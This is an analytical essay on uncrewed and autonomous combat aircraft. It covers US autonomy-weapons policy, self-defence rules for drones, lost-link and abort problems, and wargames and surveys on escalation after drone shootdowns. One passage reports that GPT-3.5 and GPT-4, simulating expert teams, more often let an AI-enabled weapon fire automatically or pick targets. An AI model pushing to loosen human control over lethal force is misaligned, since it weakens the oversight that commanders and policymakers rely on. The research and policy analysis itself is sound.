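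In 2024 the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, published *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, a study based on a wargame of a war with China over Taiwan. Its teams of experts sent uncrewed jets ahead of the crewed aircraft as decoys, jammers, sensors and missile carriers, hoping to confuse Chinese air defences and make them waste missiles. The game is good evidence of how experienced planners would like to use uncrewed jets, but weak evidence of how well the jets would perform, because the organisers of such games specify what the aircraft can do.

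The same jet can come under different American rules depending on its job. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this leaves out unarmed surveillance drones, and it also leaves out unarmed decoys. If the jet carries missiles but fires only at targets that an operator has selected, it is *semi-autonomous*, and the directive applies without requiring approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. If its software can also select targets, three of those officials must approve it before formal development and three again before fielding.

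An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and let the weapon choose targets within it. Selecting a type of aircraft is too general to count as selecting a specific target group.

### Whether an uncrewed craft may defend itself

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued standing rules of engagement that apply to American forces unless a commander's orders for a mission change them. The current version took effect in June 2005, according to the US Army lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). Under these rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

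A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. American troops may therefore sometimes fire first, provided the force is necessary and proportionate. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, gives the example of an anti-aircraft fire-control radar illuminating a military aircraft. Even before anyone has shot at them, the crew may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile that homes in on its signal.

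Lawfare then raises the question of how this rule applies to an armed drone. A drone can't hold a right, so the question is whether its commander may use the drone's weapons to protect it.

A drone that belongs to a unit could reasonably be part of what its commander may defend. The standing rules protect units and nearby American forces as well as individuals, and they define a hostile act broadly enough to include force that directly impedes a mission. Shooting down a surveillance drone would usually do that. Similarly, the handbook on rules of engagement that Commander Alan Cole and others prepared at Sanremo, a reference work for any country's forces, states that commanders acting in unit self-defence may defend "their unit, or others units of their nation", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014).

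*The Problematic Nexus*, an Air University paper on uncrewed combat aircraft, takes the opposite position under the heading "No Inherent Right to Self-Defense" and recommends keeping a human in control "for now". If the right rests on a person's interest in staying alive, it is hard to extend to an empty aircraft. The disagreement partly reflects a weakness in the rules. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Colonel Gary Corn criticises how they frame self-defence and would refocus them on the public authority to use force. It would then matter less whether anyone was aboard, and more whether the government had authorised force to protect its equipment.

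The case for shooting back is therefore fairly strong once somebody has attacked the drone. It is much weaker when there are only signs of hostile intent, because the commander must then accept a risk of killing someone innocent to avoid a possible loss of equipment. The identification model gives a rough idea of the difference. Firing at once is better than waiting only when h, the chance that the contact is hostile, is above

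M / (M + rC)

where M is the harm of killing an innocent, r the chance that a hostile contact destroys the craft during the wait, and C the own-loss weight. With M = 20 and r = 0.5, a crew that values its survival at 100 should fire if the chance of hostility is above 29%. For a drone with a weight of 5, the figure is 89%. A rule that suits the crew would make the drone far too quick to shoot.

Experience with human troops suggests that this matters. Gaston (2017), in a study of how states interpret hostile intent, quotes an investigator who considered the American use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2012. Most European states base self-defence on domestic law and read it more narrowly. Gaston also reports two objections to the narrow reading. A British soldier said it raised the risk of "guys going home in bodybags",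 and it can stop troops from protecting civilians. Only the second objection applies to an uncrewed aircraft, because danger to people it is guarding may still justify firing early, as in the earlier example of a drone that protects a crewed ship.

According to Lawfare, the standing rules let unit commanders limit individual self-defence by members of their unit. A commander could order a drone's operator to fly it out of the area when a radar locks on, or to let it be shot down, without requiring anyone to give up their life.

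### The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has a provision that looks at first like a right of self-defence for machines. Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts some weapons from senior review:

> "Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets …"

The purpose must be to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". *Operator-supervised* means a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. *Materiel* means military equipment.

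A neighbouring paragraph exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms, but on more conditions:

| Condition for exemption | Defending bases with personnel and crewed platforms | Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can intervene | Required | Required |
| Targets are equipment | Required | Required |
| Local defence only | Required | Not mentioned |
| Against urgent or saturation attacks | Required | Not mentioned |

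As written, the Department of Defense text makes it easier to field an autonomous weapon that defends machines than one that defends people. The flow chart in the same document also limits the exemption for bases and crewed platforms to urgent or saturation attacks, and sets no such limit for uncrewed vehicles. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that the drafters thought the missing conditions too obvious to repeat.

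Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that these "subtle additions" made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, so long as the weapon defending it targeted equipment, not personnel. A weapon under this exemption could still kill people, because a fighter jet with a pilot and a radar truck with a crew are both equipment.

The exemption removes one layer of approval when the armed forces develop or field a weapon. Officials must still document why the exemption applies, lawyers must still review the weapon, and the people who use it must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Those rules, not the exemption, govern whether a particular drone may shoot at a particular radar.

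The provision probably still stands, though perhaps not for long. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also required a review every year after that, an annual cycle that CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also describes. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons rather than rely on better definitions. No revised text had appeared publicly by early December.

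Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had backed its own rules.

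### Limits, aborts and lost links

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve every shot. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares how Australia's allies word such requirements and offers draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet provide them.

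Much of the supervision happens before launch. A commander chooses an area, a period and a set of targets, and the weapon should operate only within those limits. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

A time limit matters because information goes out of date. Suppose a one-way drone loses contact half an hour before it reaches the last known position of an enemy truck. At 60 km an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 30 km of that position when the drone arrives. A drone that searched the whole circle would cover more than 2,800 square kilometres, which might include roads and villages that nobody had checked. A limit on area would prevent such a wide search, even with no link.

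After launch, supervision depends on the operator's ability to intervene. The directive requires clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves, so the military must control any emergency stop.

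None of this eliminates mistakes, nor is it meant to. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The acceptable level of unintended attacks is separate from the number of aircraft a commander is willing to lose, so a force could accept many lost drones but very few unintended attacks.

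Losing the control link is the hardest case. A reusable aircraft can usually follow a programmed route home or circle until it regains contact. A one-way drone isn't designed to return, so it can carry on, crash somewhere harmless or destroy itself.

The original 2012 directive explicitly barred an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting targets after losing contact unless an authorised operator had already chosen them. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but much of the rule survives indirectly, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to select targets themselves. A drone designed to switch to choosing its own targets when jammed would therefore need that review.

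Much therefore depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Just Security, an American law and policy site, notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A unit under heavy jamming would have a strong reason to turn on the fully autonomous functions. The directive forbids commanders to do this without specific approval, but it lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out a duty to give notice of such waivers.

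### Why one-way weapons are harder to recall

Cheap one-way drones give operators fewer chances to correct a mistake than aircraft on patrol do. Suppose an operator can try to contact a weapon every ten minutes, and each attempt has a 30% chance of getting through jamming. If an aircraft on patrol has three hours left to fly, the operator gets 18 attempts and a 99.8% chance that at least one succeeds. If the operator notices an error twenty minutes before a one-way drone is due to hit its target, there are only two attempts and the chance is 51%. Jamming tends to persist, so one failure makes the next more likely and the real chance would often be lower.

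A better link would help, but it would raise the price of a weapon valued mainly for being cheap, and it may reveal the drone's position. Designers of expendable weapons therefore have good reasons to fit a simple link or none at all.

Supervision becomes even harder with large numbers of drones. If a force launches 1,000 drones and an abort command reaches 99% of them, ten carry on. An operator who spent ten seconds checking each drone would need almost three hours to check them all. A single command to the whole group is much faster, but it also stops the attacks that were going well, so a commander may hesitate to send it.

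Engineers could design a drone to attack only if it keeps receiving permission, rather than to attack unless someone recalls it. American nuclear bombers followed this principle in the Cold War, turning back at a set point unless they received an order to go on. The principle suits expendable weapons in one respect, because crashing a $35,000 drone for lack of a signal costs very little. But it also lets an enemy stop the whole attack by jamming the signal. The commander then loses the mission as well as the drones, and a low own-loss weight does not make the failed mission any more acceptable.

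China's 2022 working paper defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features: it cannot be stopped, it is lethal, it operates entirely without human control, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can learn in ways that take it beyond human expectations. The definition seems to require all five, so it would not cover a one-way drone that nobody can recall but that neither learns in flight nor attacks indiscriminately. It would also not cover nearly any weapon now in service, which makes the category a weak restraint.

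### Two views of command

People who expect uncrewed weapons to improve control argue that a commander with no crew to protect can tell a machine to wait, take a closer look, withdraw or accept destruction. An officer can give human troops some of these orders, but they put the troops in more danger and the troops may not obey. The law may also come to expect more caution. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and China but not the United States, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Danger to a crew can limit what is feasible, so a commander using an uncrewed drone has less excuse for not checking.

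The argument depends on a working link or on caution programmed in advance. It also assumes that the commander wants to use this freedom for restraint, but the commander could also use it to press an attack that a crew would have questioned. Pilots who think an order is reckless can object before take-off or turn back on the way, which is an informal check that a drone doesn't provide.

The opposing view is that cheap losses get less scrutiny. When an aircraft goes down with its crew, there is an inquiry, and families and politicians demand answers. The loss of a $35,000 drone may only be recorded in a supply report, even if the drone was somewhere it should not have been. If nobody investigates these losses, nobody learns which drones left their area or picked the wrong target.

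Responsibility for a mistaken attack can also be hard to assign, because the commander can blame the operator, the operator can blame the software, and the manufacturer can blame the conditions in which the unit used it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the problems of autonomous weapons, including accountability. Under the usual doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. A weapon isn't a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine is hard to apply unless a person acted wrongly.

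The directive partly addresses this objection by placing duties of care on everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon, so no level of command can claim that the rules applied only to another. The 2026 White House memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, privacy and civil liberties that does not mention mistaken attacks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the existing checks work. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon had disclosed little about which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Government auditors have had more access to a related office, which promotes the responsible use of AI across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts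 in its plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. These failings show that oversight is thin, but they affect AI of all kinds and officials blamed competing priorities, so they are not evidence that the department neglected oversight because it can more easily accept losing uncrewed weapons.

A single command for military drone operations might make responsibility clearer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had announced one on 30 September. Two months later, its organisers were still setting near-term deadlines to firm it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command could set common rules for lost links and collect reports on lost machines, but it could also give the operator, the field commander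 and the manufacturer another organisation to blame.

The two views are compatible. Uncrewed weapons give commanders more ways to be careful but less reason to be, because they remove the grief and publicity that used to punish carelessness. An armed force could replace some of that pressure by requiring a short inquiry whenever a weapon, whatever its cost, left its permitted area or failed to respond to an abort command. Directive 3000.09 already requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to show when it needs further testing, but it does not require an inquiry into each loss.

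## Wargames and surveys on whether losing machines leads to escalation

Real cases of governments losing drones are few and differ in many ways, so researchers have also asked military officers and members of the public how they would respond in invented crises. Much of this work is by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a former US Air Force intelligence officer.

### One shootdown, with and without a crew

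For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg ran comparative wargames, in which several groups play the same scenario with one feature changed. In autumn 2017 he randomly divided 28 players into seven teams. All the players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had thirty minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

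In the scenario, the United States was supporting Dakastan, a fictional ally, in a border dispute with neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft that does similar work, and that all four people aboard had died.

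| What the teams recommended or discussed | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

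The players who lost a drone joked about it. One asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Another said Katunia was helping the air force to retire its old Predators. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But no team wanted to ignore the loss, because Katunia might then attack again, perhaps targeting a crewed aircraft. One team moved its flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. A second put American forces on higher alert and sent another reconnaissance flight, a third planned a show of force, and the fourth threatened sanctions and gave future drones a fighter escort. The escort would have put pilots back within range of the missiles, so the next incident could have been much more dangerous.

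The three teams that had lost a crew were angrier. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel. But they also tried to limit the damage. One chose to bomb aircraft hangars because few people were likely to be inside. Another would attack only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. On the third, an Air Force cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change. After a long argument, the others overruled the officer and chose to hit a single missile site from Dakastani airspace.

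Lin-Greenberg calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint". Because drones carry no crew, governments send them more readily but also retaliate more mildly when they lose one. He expected the milder retaliation partly because planners would see less need to weaken an enemy that had destroyed only a machine, and partly because they would be less angry and so less willing to take risks. The games support the practical reason better than the emotional one. Both sets of teams spent most of their time on how to prevent further attacks, and nobody spoke openly of revenge. Teams that lost a drone also worried about looking weak more often than he had expected.

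The split between the two sets of teams is notable for such a small study. If the same three teams would have chosen strikes whatever the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed games only once in 35 times. Still, in *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg compares the method with drug trials and says that hundreds of games would be ideal. The main strength of the seven games is that they show players' reasons, whereas a survey would have recorded only their final choices. In one drone game, according to his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the team first agreed to destroy the missile site and then settled for a show of force because it feared escalation.

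The design has two other limits. Katunia had no players, so the games measured the first American response but not what Katunia would have done next. The crewed games also differed from the drone games in two important ways, because people were aboard and they died.

### Whether deaths explain the difference

Lin-Greenberg used surveys to separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew dying. In the scenario, a rival shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft is either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 whose pilot dies, is captured or is rescued. Respondents chose one of five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. His article reports that 158 officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a U-2, even when the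 U-2's pilot survived. His dissertation gives a full breakdown for 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. In the table, "military response" means a show of force or an airstrike.

| What the rival's attack did | Officers: military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: military response | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed a drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Destroyed a crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
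| Destroyed a crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Destroyed a crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

Nobody died in either of the first two cases, but the public was about twice as likely to want an airstrike after the rescue. Deaths therefore explain only part of the difference. Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, whatever happens to the pilot, and that the pilot's survival may look like luck. The 78 officers' answers showed the same pattern, but only 19 officers considered each of the first two cases, so the difference in their answers could easily be due to chance.

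More than a third of the public respondents who read about the loss of a drone considered it a low-stakes event, compared with about 1% of those who read that a pilot had died. "No Blood, No Foul," one wrote. Some disagreed, including an Air Force lieutenant colonel who thought that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response", although a death would be far more tragic. After a drone loss, 24% of the public wanted a military response if the rival was weak, and 16% if it was strong.

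These surveys measure the effect of having a crew aboard more precisely than seven wargames can. But respondents answered alone, without debate, and could choose nothing more severe than a limited airstrike, so the surveys could not record whether a pilot's death made anyone want a much larger attack.

### More missions and more shootdowns

The theory also concerns the decision to attack. In another survey, the same 78 officers considered an attack on a chemical weapons plant in a hostile state. The mission had a moderate chance of success, and the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking whatever force the United States sent. In this scenario, 63% of the officers would launch the attack with drones, 31% with crewed bombers and 8% with special forces on the ground.

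Among the public, by contrast, between 52% and 61% supported the mission whichever force carried it out, and the differences were small enough to be chance. In a larger public survey that varied the odds of success, drones raised support, but the chance of success made a much bigger difference. People would rather send troops on a mission likely to succeed than send drones on one likely to fail. So having drones may make officers much more willing to act, while voters care more about whether the action will work.

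The wargame players also had to choose between the Predator and the Liberty for a reconnaissance flight along Katunia's border. Six of the seven teams chose the drone alone, and the seventh chose to send both. One player suggested using the drone as "bait to test adversary reactions". Others wanted it back, even though it had no crew to protect. One team routed it around the air defences, kept it high and varied its flight times, although this would probably make the images worse.

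Four of the seven teams thought Katunia would be more likely to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's other experiments suggest they were right to worry, at least if Katunia's officers think like American ones. He asked the 78 officers how far they would go against an armed aircraft that approached a coalition base and didn't answer its radio. Of the officers, 51% would shoot it down if it was a drone and 10% if it was a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

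Officers explained this partly by saying that shooting down a drone kills nobody. They also judged the drone more threatening, although the two aircraft behaved identically. When explaining their choice, 59% of those facing the drone mentioned hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36% of those facing the jet. In a wargame version, teams facing a crewed jet wondered whether its pilot was lost, defecting or had a broken radio. A player facing a drone called it a "unilateral attack" within moments. Some teams also skipped steps that give an intruder a chance to leave. One team planned to go straight from interception to shooting because a fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots would have little effect with nobody aboard to see them.

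Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make military confrontations more frequent but that these are unlikely to escalate. Even if so, the total amount of escalation may rise. Suppose that 100 aircraft intrude on a rival. At the officers' rates, the rival shoots down 51 if they are drones, or 10 if they are crewed jets. If 21% of the drone losses and 57% of the jet losses lead to an airstrike, as in the officers' shootdown survey, there are about 11 airstrikes over drones, compared with 6 over crewed jets. The public's answers give about 3 and 2. The gap would widen if the government also sent drones more often.

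This rough calculation combines small samples from two different scenarios, assumes that every jet's pilot dies, and counts only the retaliation, not the deaths before it. But milder retaliation reduces the total only if it outweighs the extra flights and shootdowns, and these surveys don't show that it does.

### When players wanted a crew aboard

In another scenario, Lin-Greenberg asked players to plan a show of force after a rogue state had launched an intercontinental missile. They could send a crewed B-2 bomber or an uncrewed version with similar abilities. As signalling theory predicts, players sometimes chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times.

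Many teams asked to send both the crewed and the uncrewed bomber. Lin-Greenberg said that the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed one "signaled capability and robustness". The report doesn't give a count of the teams' choices, and the scenario had no opponent. The result therefore shows only what some American officers think would impress an enemy, and they may be wrong.

### Software that decides at machine speed

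People made all the decisions in Lin-Greenberg's scenarios. RAND, an American research organisation, studied what might happen when software makes some of the decisions. Its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) includes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published an account of the moves in the game.

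In the wargame, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully automatic, while China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side and failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous patrol aircraft. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleet. The fleet withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game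 had gone on.

RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are at the front, which was mainly how the United States and Japan fought. It considered escalation much more likely when machines decide and people are at the front, which was mainly how China fought. Because the two sides differed in both who decided and who was at the front, one game can't show how much each difference contributed to escalation, though the order of events gives some clues.

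China may have considered the cargo ship and patrol aircraft safe targets because nobody was aboard, much as Lin-Greenberg's officers were quicker to shoot at drones. But after an attack that had destroyed only machines, the allies killed a submarine's crew. This is only weak evidence against Lin-Greenberg's findings, because his teams had lost one drone, while the allies had already endured a blockade and the sinking of a ship. He also expects repeated attacks on drones to bring harsher responses, particularly from states with few to spare.

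The effect of speed is harder to find. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but in the Sasakawa account the clearest misunderstanding came from the one-ship blockade, which was puzzling but not fast. The allied missile defences could have reacted at machine speed, but nothing happened. RAND says players used settings that allowed this to signal resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, but the Chinese players seem not to have been intimidated.

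The case against speed therefore depends more on argument than on this game. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, makes that argument in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that could lose much of its force within minutes has a reason to strike first. Leaders may have no time to exchange messages once fighting starts. Software built to exploit every opening might respond to an enemy's deliberate pause by attacking harder. Laird imagines NATO swarms destroying air defences in Kaliningrad, which Russia might mistake for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar fear of "flash wars".

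Most of these dangers do not depend on whether anyone is aboard. A Predator has nobody aboard, but its ground crew reacts at human speed, while a warship with its missile defences on automatic reacts at machine speed with hundreds of sailors aboard. An experiment that compared all four combinations, with and without a crew and with people or software deciding, could separate the effect of removing the crew from that of letting software decide. RAND's game instead shows one way a crisis could escalate out of control. It allowed both sides to respond to each other, which Lin-Greenberg's games did not, but a single run is little evidence of how likely that outcome is.

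RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the choice of the crewed bomber. Yet it found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The two findings are compatible if allies judge a commitment by the whole force and enemies pay more attention to whose lives are at stake, but the game was too small to establish this.

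### Letting an AI-enabled weapon fire

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which tested how much freedom people would give such a weapon. It put 107 national security experts into 21 teams to advise the American president in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small vessels of the Chinese maritime militia had gathered around an American carrier group. The teams had to set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. They could let it fire automatically, use it only to pick targets, or leave it unused.

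The experiment gave teams different information about the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' choices, although the answers hinted at some effect of accuracy. Each comparison split only 21 teams between two conditions, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. The result is therefore weak evidence for the worrying possibility that experts would give an inaccurate weapon as much freedom as an accurate one.

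The president's instructions ranked protecting American lives first, preventing damage to the carrier group second and avoiding escalation third. Because more than the weapon was at risk, as in the earlier example of a drone guarding a crewed ship, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would let a weapon hold its fire when only the weapon was at risk. In the second part of the game, all teams learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed members of the militia. Their responses depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. The teams did not get to decide whether to use the weapon again with the same information about its accuracy, which would have been a useful test of whether a mistake makes people more careful.

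Lamparth and colleagues also had two language models simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 allowed automatic firing more often than the human experts did, and GPT-4 more often let the weapon pick targets. Both models are very old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models would recommend.

### From Predators to cheap autonomous weapons

The Predator in Lin-Greenberg's wargame was not autonomous, and it cost just over $4 million, more than a hundred times the price of a LUCAS, the American one-way attack drone. The price seems to have mattered little, since players still called the aircraft "a mostly disposable asset". Losing one cheaper drone should therefore provoke no more anger than losing a Predator, and probably less.

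Repeated losses could change this, and armed forces buy cheap drones expecting to lose many of them. If each loss had a 2% chance of leading to an airstrike, the chance of at least one airstrike after 50 losses would be about 64%. The chance per loss may fall as losses become routine, or rise as they start to weaken the force. Lin-Greenberg's teams lost only one drone, so his results can't show which is more likely.

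The purpose of the weapon matters more than its price. The drones Lin-Greenberg studied were unarmed and flying where they had a right to be, so their owner was the victim of an attack. The owner of a one-way attack drone is the attacker, has already accepted the drone's loss and has little reason to avenge it. Escalation then depends mainly on the government that was attacked and on what the drone hit. If the drone kills people, the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found after the loss of a machine does not apply.

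Autonomy can also leave both sides unsure whether an aircraft crossed a border deliberately, whereas the owner of a remotely piloted aircraft can be fairly sure what its operator ordered. This uncertainty could help calm a crisis, because a government can blame a malfunction and its opponent may choose to believe it. But players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were slower to imagine innocent explanations for a drone than for a crewed jet. An autonomous drone that didn't answer its radio would probably get even less benefit of the doubt, especially if it was flying in a group of fifty.

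*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes another RAND game, which did include both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The game tested how they would perform in fights between small ground units, so it doesn't fill this gap. It would help more to make a simple change to Lin-Greenberg's survey, telling some respondents that an operator had been flying the lost drone and others that software had. If the two groups gave similar answers, his results would be much easier to apply to autonomous weapons.

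### Whether rivals would react like Americans

Nearly all of this evidence on retaliation comes from Americans. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that he had not run the study with foreign officers. He had met a retired Chinese officer of roughly one-star rank who talked about casualties, drones and crewed aircraft much as American officers do. That is mildly encouraging, but one conversation is weak evidence of how China's leaders would behave in a crisis.

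Real reactions may differ from those in the wargames. The Chinese Communist Party has considerable control over the news, so it could play down a pilot's death that would cause an outcry in the United States. It could also present the loss of a drone as a national insult if it wanted support for a harsh response. A state with only a few advanced drones might be more concerned about losing one than the US Air Force was about losing its ageing Predators. The players in the wargames were mostly officers below the top ranks, while a president or party leader would make the final decision.

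Lin-Greenberg found that many players assumed a rival would show the same restraint after losing a drone as they would. One player described shooting down a foreign drone as a "non-escalation". This assumption would be most dangerous when an officer is deciding whether to shoot, because if the rival disagrees, shooting down the drone could start the crisis that restraint was supposed to prevent.

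Clearer rules for encounters could reduce the number of such decisions. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop wargame, run by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which uncrewed American craft met Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for their own drones and vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. An uncrewed craft that keeps its distance and behaves predictably is less likely to collide, whatever the other side does. This advice is sensible for patrols, but it does not apply to weapons sent across a border to attack.

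## Crises in which uncrewed aircraft were shot down or sent across borders

Unlike Lin-Greenberg's wargames, real crises have a live opponent and real consequences, but nobody can rerun one with a crew aboard the aircraft to see what would have changed. Crises also differ from one another in what each side lost, how much each feared war, and whether anyone was sure what had happened.

### The Global Hawk over the Strait of Hormuz

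On 20 June 2019, Iranian forces shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million, over or near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had violated its airspace, and the United States said it had stayed over international waters. In statements collected by the Iran Primer (2019), a United States Institute of Peace website, President Trump said, "We didn't have a man or woman in the drone," and that having someone aboard "would have made a big, big difference". He planned a strike on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then stopped it. He said he did so because a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States instead imposed more sanctions and, as Lin-Greenberg notes, launched a cyberattack.

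Trump's restraint after the Global Hawk was shot down is the best real evidence that an empty aircraft makes it easier to hold back, because he gave that as his reason. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* goes further, concluding that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the Global Hawk was a drone. But Trump had other reasons to hold back. He had long opposed a war in the Middle East (Fortune, 2019), and he suspected that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) also questioned his story, since commanders would normally provide a casualty estimate long before the last few minutes. If he was already looking for a way out, the empty drone may have been more of a justification than a cause. The evidence supports little more than the modest claim in Schleusener's summary of Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*, that the absence of American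 casualties made it politically easier to step back.

The head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace division said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had also entered Iranian airspace, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. He had an interest in making Iran look restrained. But if his account was true, Iran wanted to send a message and picked the target that would kill nobody. Without the drone, it might not have shot anything down. The shootdown was the third attack on an American drone in two weeks. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had shot down a Reaper on 6 June, and Iran had fired at another and missed on 13 June.

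### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The fighters had flown near the drone for 30 to 40 minutes before the collision, after which its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* describes the collision as the first direct physical contact between the two countries' forces since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

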